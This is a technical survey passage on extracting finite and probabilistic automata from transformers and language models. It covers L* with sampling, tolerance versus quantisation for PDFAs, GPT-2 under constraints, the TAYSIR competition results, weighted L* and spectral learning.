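The 53 states do not measure the transformer's irregularity either. When a tree has the wrong shape but its string is balanced, the second learner labels it "reject", because a correctly shaped tree already covers that string. This rule alone can force new states. Suppose a network accepts everything, and consider trees in which *n* opening brackets form a chain along their right children, followed by *m* closing brackets. If *n* and *m* differ, the string is unbalanced and the network accepts it, but if they are equal and at least two, the learner labels the tree "reject". No finite tree automaton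 can reproduce these labels, because it would have to compare two unlimited counts. In da Silva and Yovine's test with a target that accepts every string, the automaton grew from 2 to 21 states. The rule adds no states if the network rejects all unbalanced strings, so the growth to 53 proves that the transformer makes mistakes, but how many of the states describe those mistakes is unknown.

Because each pass through the transformer was slow, da Silva and Yovine set ε = δ = 0.05 and limited the trees to depth five. With these settings, the first equivalence query needs only 74 trees and the tenth 199, and an accepted automaton may be wrong on up to 5% of such trees. A uniform distribution over trees also gives more weight to strings that many trees encode. They also tried a transformer whose positions attend only backwards. It rejected every non-empty string they sampled, and both learners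 returned a single-state automaton.

### Cost and coverage compared with the partition method

When equivalence queries use sampling, the size of each batch can be calculated in advance from ε, δ and the query's number, and it doesn't depend on the network's activations. The partition search can finish within a fraction of a second when the vectors fall into a few tight groups, but it may never finish if the transformer gives prefixes from different states the same last vector. Sampling avoids this problem because it compares only labels.

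The two searches also miss different mistakes. The partition search rarely tries long strings, while sampling can use any length the experimenter chooses. Adriaensen and Maene's 2024 transformers for "starts with 1" often gave different answers from the extracted machine on random strings of 1,000 symbols, so a handful of such strings would probably have refuted that machine. Both searches miss the 54-symbol string that the "only ones" model gets wrong. Guided tests would be unlikely to find it either, because even if they started from the garbage state with the prefix 0, they would still have to draw 53 ones in a row.

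None of these studies ran the partition search and a sampling search on the same transformer. Such a comparison could use the public archive of TAYSIR's *Transformers+RNN*, which includes several transformers that the organisers trained on the same data but left out of the competition.

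## Transformers that output next-symbol probabilities

After each prefix of a string, a language model gives a probability for every symbol that could come next and for the end of the string, rather than accepting or rejecting it. The corresponding machine is a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), a Moore machine whose output labels are such distributions. It changes state exactly as a DFA does. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols along the path and the probability of ending in the last state.

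A membership query to a language model returns a distribution over the next symbol. L* could treat each distribution as a label if the network produced only a few different ones, but a trained network hardly ever gives two prefixes exactly the same probabilities. Nearly every one-symbol extension therefore has a new row, so the table never closes and L* never proposes its first automaton.

### Why a tolerance does not define states

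*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) treats two rows as equal if their corresponding entries differ by at most a tolerance *t*. The entries are next-symbol probabilities because the probability of a whole string shrinks with its length. A string of 20 symbols, each with probability 1/2, has a probability of about one in a million, so any practical tolerance would make all long strings look alike.

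Suppose *t* = 0.1, and the network gives the symbol 1 a probability of 0.50 after the prefix *u*, 0.58 after *v* and 0.66 after *w*. Then *v* matches both *u* and *w*, since each difference is 0.08, but *u* and *w* differ by 0.16 and do not match. Being in the same state has to be transitive, so if *v* shares a state with both *u* and *w*, then *u* and *w* share it too. The learner can group *v* with *u* or with *w*, and the data give no reason to prefer either. The number of states can also depend on the order of the queries. If *v* enters the table first, *u* and *w* both match it and one state is enough. If *u* comes first, *v* matches it but *w* needs its own state. In longer chains, the probabilities at the two ends can be much further apart, since thirteen values in steps of 0.08 lead from 0.02 to 0.98.

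Weiss and colleagues deal with this by clustering the rows in four steps:

1. Group the rows roughly by similarity.
2. Split every group whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol.
3. Split the groups further until any two rows in a group are within the tolerance.
4. Repeat step 2, because step 3 may have created new conflicts.

The resulting automaton is deterministic and stays within *t* of the network on every prefix in the table, even if the learner stops early. The grouping is still not unique. For equivalence queries, the program samples strings from both the network and the proposed automaton and compares their two distributions after every prefix.

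They tested the method on LSTMs. For three small languages in which the next symbol can depend on symbols arbitrarily far back, it recovered the structure of the target automata, with nine, five and four states, in 15 to 73 seconds. It did much worse on ten networks trained on data from a sequence-prediction competition, which included natural language and software. Seven of the ten extracted automata had close to 5,000 states, the maximum number of prefixes allowed in the table. For six of those seven, a simple table that predicts the next symbol from the last few made fewer errors than the extracted automaton.

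The tolerance can greatly affect the result. For one network with 20 symbols, *t* = 0.1 led the program to accept a one-state automaton whose most likely next symbol differed from the network's in 37.6% of predictions. With *t* = 0.05 and no cut-off for rare continuations, the automaton had 152 states and differed in 9.3% of predictions.

Weiss and colleagues note that the algorithm also runs on transformers, because it uses only the model's outputs, but that the analogy to PDFAs no longer holds. A transformer has no state that it updates symbol by symbol, so the extracted automaton's states, which are groups of prefixes with similar predictions, need not correspond to anything inside the model.

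### Classes of distributions

The tolerance has a more serious problem than ambiguous groups, because infinitely many prefixes can fail to match one another even when a one-state automaton is within the tolerance on every string. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) describes a language model over a single symbol that continues the string with probability 0.4 after certain lengths, which lie further and further apart, and 0.6 after all others. If *t* = 0.15, a one-state automaton that always gives 0.5 is within the tolerance. But for any two of infinitely many prefixes, some continuation leads one to 0.4 and the other to 0.6, which differ by more than *t*.

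A learner that builds its states from matching rows would never find the one-state automaton. Each of its states groups only prefixes with 0.4 or only prefixes with 0.6, so no state gets the value 0.5. With exact equivalence queries, it would receive counterexamples forever.

Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine instead divide the distributions into fixed classes before learning starts. One method, quantisation, divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals. Two distributions belong to the same class if, for every symbol, their probabilities fall in the same interval. With κ = 10, 0.50 and 0.58 fall in one interval and 0.66 in the next, regardless of the order of the queries. Other methods ignore the exact probabilities and group distributions that have the same *r* most likely symbols, with or without requiring the same order.

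Belonging to the same class is transitive, so the Myhill-Nerode criterion carries over. Two prefixes are equivalent if, after every continuation, the model's distributions for them are in the same class. If there are finitely many classes of prefixes and equivalence queries are answered exactly, L* with this comparison ends with a smallest PDFA whose distribution after every prefix is in the same class as the model's.

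The drawback of quantisation is that it can separate close probabilities and merge more distant ones, depending on where the interval edges fall. With κ = 10, the learner separates 0.59 from 0.61 but not 0.50 from 0.59. Weiss and colleagues had considered quantisation and thought it might be too aggressive for this reason. The edges can also determine whether learning ends. In the example with 0.4 and 0.6, κ = 3 puts both values in the middle interval and one state suffices, but κ = 2 separates them and leaves infinitely many classes of prefixes.

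### GPT-2 under constraints

A language model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments it reads as symbols. Each state of the automaton would need a transition for each one. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* by running GPT-2 alongside a guiding automaton that determines which symbols may come next. They set the probabilities of all other symbols to zero and rescale those of the allowed symbols.

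Because many of the probabilities are zero, prefixes have to be compared differently. The model's predictions after an impossible continuation don't matter, so two prefixes that differ only in those predictions can share a state. The learner, Omit-Zero, never queries such continuations. It adapts a quantisation-based learner from 2023 and stores its results in a decision tree. On random automata with about 1,000 states, it was roughly 24 times faster than the version that queries everything.

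In one test, Carrasco and colleagues extracted a PDFA from GPT-2 restricted to writing numbers between 0 and 1 digit by digit. They used κ = 100 and a limit of 30 seconds, then drew 10,000 numbers each from GPT-2 and the PDFA. The two samples did not differ significantly in statistical tests, with p-values from 0.49 to 0.99. This is good evidence that the PDFA is close to GPT-2 on this task, although a larger sample might reveal a difference.

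The result was worse when they allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which contain several digits. Given ten times as long to learn, the PDFA still matched GPT-2 on the first digit (p = 0.76), but it clearly failed the finer tests of the numbers and their lengths. The larger alphabet is a likely reason, since each state needs about a hundred times as many transitions and the learner therefore probably explored far fewer prefixes in depth.

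Another test concerned gender bias. The guiding automaton allowed ten professions or fields after "The man was trained in" and "The woman was trained in", and the program kept only the two most likely. The results depended heavily on whether the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, put a space before each word:

| Prompt | With space | Without space |
|---|---|---|
| The man | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
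| The woman | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

The word "medicine" is one token with a leading space and three without it. In the second case, the program multiplies the three tokens' probabilities, and the word directly follows "in", as in "inmedicine". Such text is rare in GPT-2's training data, so the right-hand column is probably weak evidence of which words the model associates with the two prompts. An automaton that accurately reproduces the model's probabilities can still be misleading if its symbols do not correspond to ordinary text.

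### The competition's language models

The TAYSIR competition included ten language models, one of them a transformer. For each model, a submission had to predict the probability that the network gives to each test string. The score used the mean squared error, multiplied by a million, instead of the error rate.

The winners, Muškardin and colleagues, turned the probabilities into a small set of labels. They sorted the network's outputs on the validation strings, split the list into groups with equal numbers of outputs, and represented each group by its mean. Every new output gets the label of the nearest mean. For example, the outputs 0.01, 0.015 and 0.02 might form one group with mean 0.015, while 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5 form another with mean 0.45. These groups are classes, like the intervals of quantisation, but they are narrower where outputs are common. The winners then learned an ordinary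 Moore machine, using 10 to 20 groups for nine of the networks and 200 for the other.

Mayr and colleagues extracted PDFAs with quantisation. The table shows the five networks on which at least one team had an error above 0.001.

| Network | Muškardin: states | Muškardin: error | Mayr: states | Mayr: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 866 | 0.175 | 14 | 0.377 |
| 2 | 131 | 0.0097 | 32 | 0.0086 |
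| 6 | 318 | 0.197 | 17 | 0.454 |
| 8 | 162 | 0.044 | 4 | 0.0054 |
| 10 | 1,412 | 0.124 | 218 | 0.183 |

The PDFAs are far smaller, and two of them are also more accurate. Their small size probably reflects early stopping more than successful merging, so it is not a sign that the networks are simple. None of the PDFAs passed the sampling test that served as an equivalence query, so the learner stopped when it ran out of time. For eight of the ten networks, Mayr and colleagues used κ = 10,000 or 100,000, which comes close to requiring exact equality. Longer runs gave worse results.

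The errors are also hard to interpret. An error of 0.2 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.0004, but most long strings have tiny probabilities. If nearly all the test strings had probabilities below 0.0004, an automaton that always predicts zero would do at least as well. Neither team reports the error of such an automaton. The choice of strings mattered, since the PDFA for network 2 had an error of 6,170 on the validation strings and 0.0086 on the hidden test strings. Neither report singles out the transformer, so these results don't show whether it was harder to extract an automaton from it than from the recurrent networks.

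Some networks return only the probability of a whole string. Baumgartner and Verwer (2024) present a learner for this case in *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries*. It infers next-symbol probabilities from the probabilities of the strings it queries.

### Exact learning of weighted automata

A weighted automaton generalises the PDFA. Each transition has a weight, such as a probability or a cost, and the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. *An L\* Algorithm for Deterministic Weighted Regular Languages* (Pasti, Karagöz and colleagues, 2024) extends L\* to such automata without any tolerance.

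Their table contains the weights of whole strings, and they compare rows up to a constant factor. If one prefix has the row (0.2, 0.1) and another has (0.4, 0.2), the two can share a state, because the factor of two belongs to the path that led there and not to what follows. The algorithm finds a minimal automaton in polynomial time under three assumptions:

- It must be possible to divide the weights.
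- Some deterministic weighted automaton must generate the target exactly. Unlike with DFAs, this does not hold for every target that a nondeterministic automaton can generate.
- The teacher must answer both kinds of query exactly.

A trained transformer usually meets only the first of these. Its rows are rarely exactly proportional, so the algorithm would keep adding states. The equivalence query also has no exact answer. Pasti and colleagues acknowledge that finite automata cannot represent every language model efficiently and that in practice one may have to learn a simplified version.

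### Rewriting attention as a recurrence

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose a method that uses no equivalence queries. They rewrite attention as a recurrent network, then compute a weighted automaton from a large fixed table of outputs. Their transformer has a single attention layer and no position encoding.

Besides its key and value, each position has a query vector (unrelated to the queries of L*). The weight that the last position *n* gives to position *j* is proportional to *e* raised to the dot product of the query vector *q*ₙ and the key *k*ⱼ. At each position in the string, the recurrence updates the logarithm of the total weight so far and the weighted values. After the last position, these two quantities give the attention output at *n*. As printed, the construction divides by the total weight twice. With two positions whose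 dot products are both zero, it gives a quarter of the sum of the values instead of half. Leaving out the final division corrects this.

The more serious problem is that every step uses *q*ₙ, which depends on the last symbol, and a network reading from left to right has not yet read that symbol. If the string continues with a different symbol, the query vector changes, and the program has to recompute the totals from the beginning. The recurrence therefore computes the output for one string but does not provide a state that carries over from each prefix to the next, as an automaton needs. It also does not fit the paper's definition of a recurrent network, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol.

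Keeping separate totals for every possible last symbol repairs the construction for this simple model. It is enough to store the last symbol and how often each symbol has occurred, because nothing else affects the output. However, these counts can take infinitely many values. The repair also fails for realistic transformers, where position encodings and additional layers make the query vector depend on more than the last symbol.

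The second stage, spectral learning, doesn't need the recurrence, because the transformer can supply the outputs it uses. These outputs fill a table called a Hankel matrix, whose entry in row *p* and column *s* is the model's output for the string *ps*. The table resembles the one in L*, but spectral learning depends on its rank, the largest number of rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others. If the infinite table has rank *d*, a weighted automaton with *d* states can compute the function exactly. If the rank is higher than *r*, a singular value decomposition can keep the directions with the *r* largest singular values, which gives an approximate automaton with *r* states. The automaton is generally nondeterministic, so a prefix corresponds to a vector of weights rather than a single state.

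Even simple attention can have infinite rank. Suppose the model gives all positions equal weight and outputs the share of ones in the string. Take prefixes of total length *i*, each a 1 followed by zeros, and suffixes of *j* zeros. The model's outputs, 1/(*i* + *j*), form the Hilbert matrix, which has full rank at every size, so no finite weighted automaton can compute this model exactly on all strings. For strings of limited length, a small automaton can still come close, since the Hilbert matrix has only a few large singular values.

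The main practical obstacle is the size of the table. Agarwal and colleagues use all strings of up to θ symbols as both prefixes and suffixes, and the number of strings grows exponentially with θ. For a binary alphabet and θ = 10, there are 2,047 strings, so the table has about 4.2 million cells. For GPT-2's 994 numeric tokens, even θ = 2 requires almost a trillion cells. The decomposition takes time proportional to the cube of the number of prefixes. L* chooses its strings based on earlier answers and can skip most of these combinations, while this method fills in every cell before computing any states. Agarwal and colleagues recognise the exponential cost as a fundamental barrier and have not yet tried the method on a real transformer.
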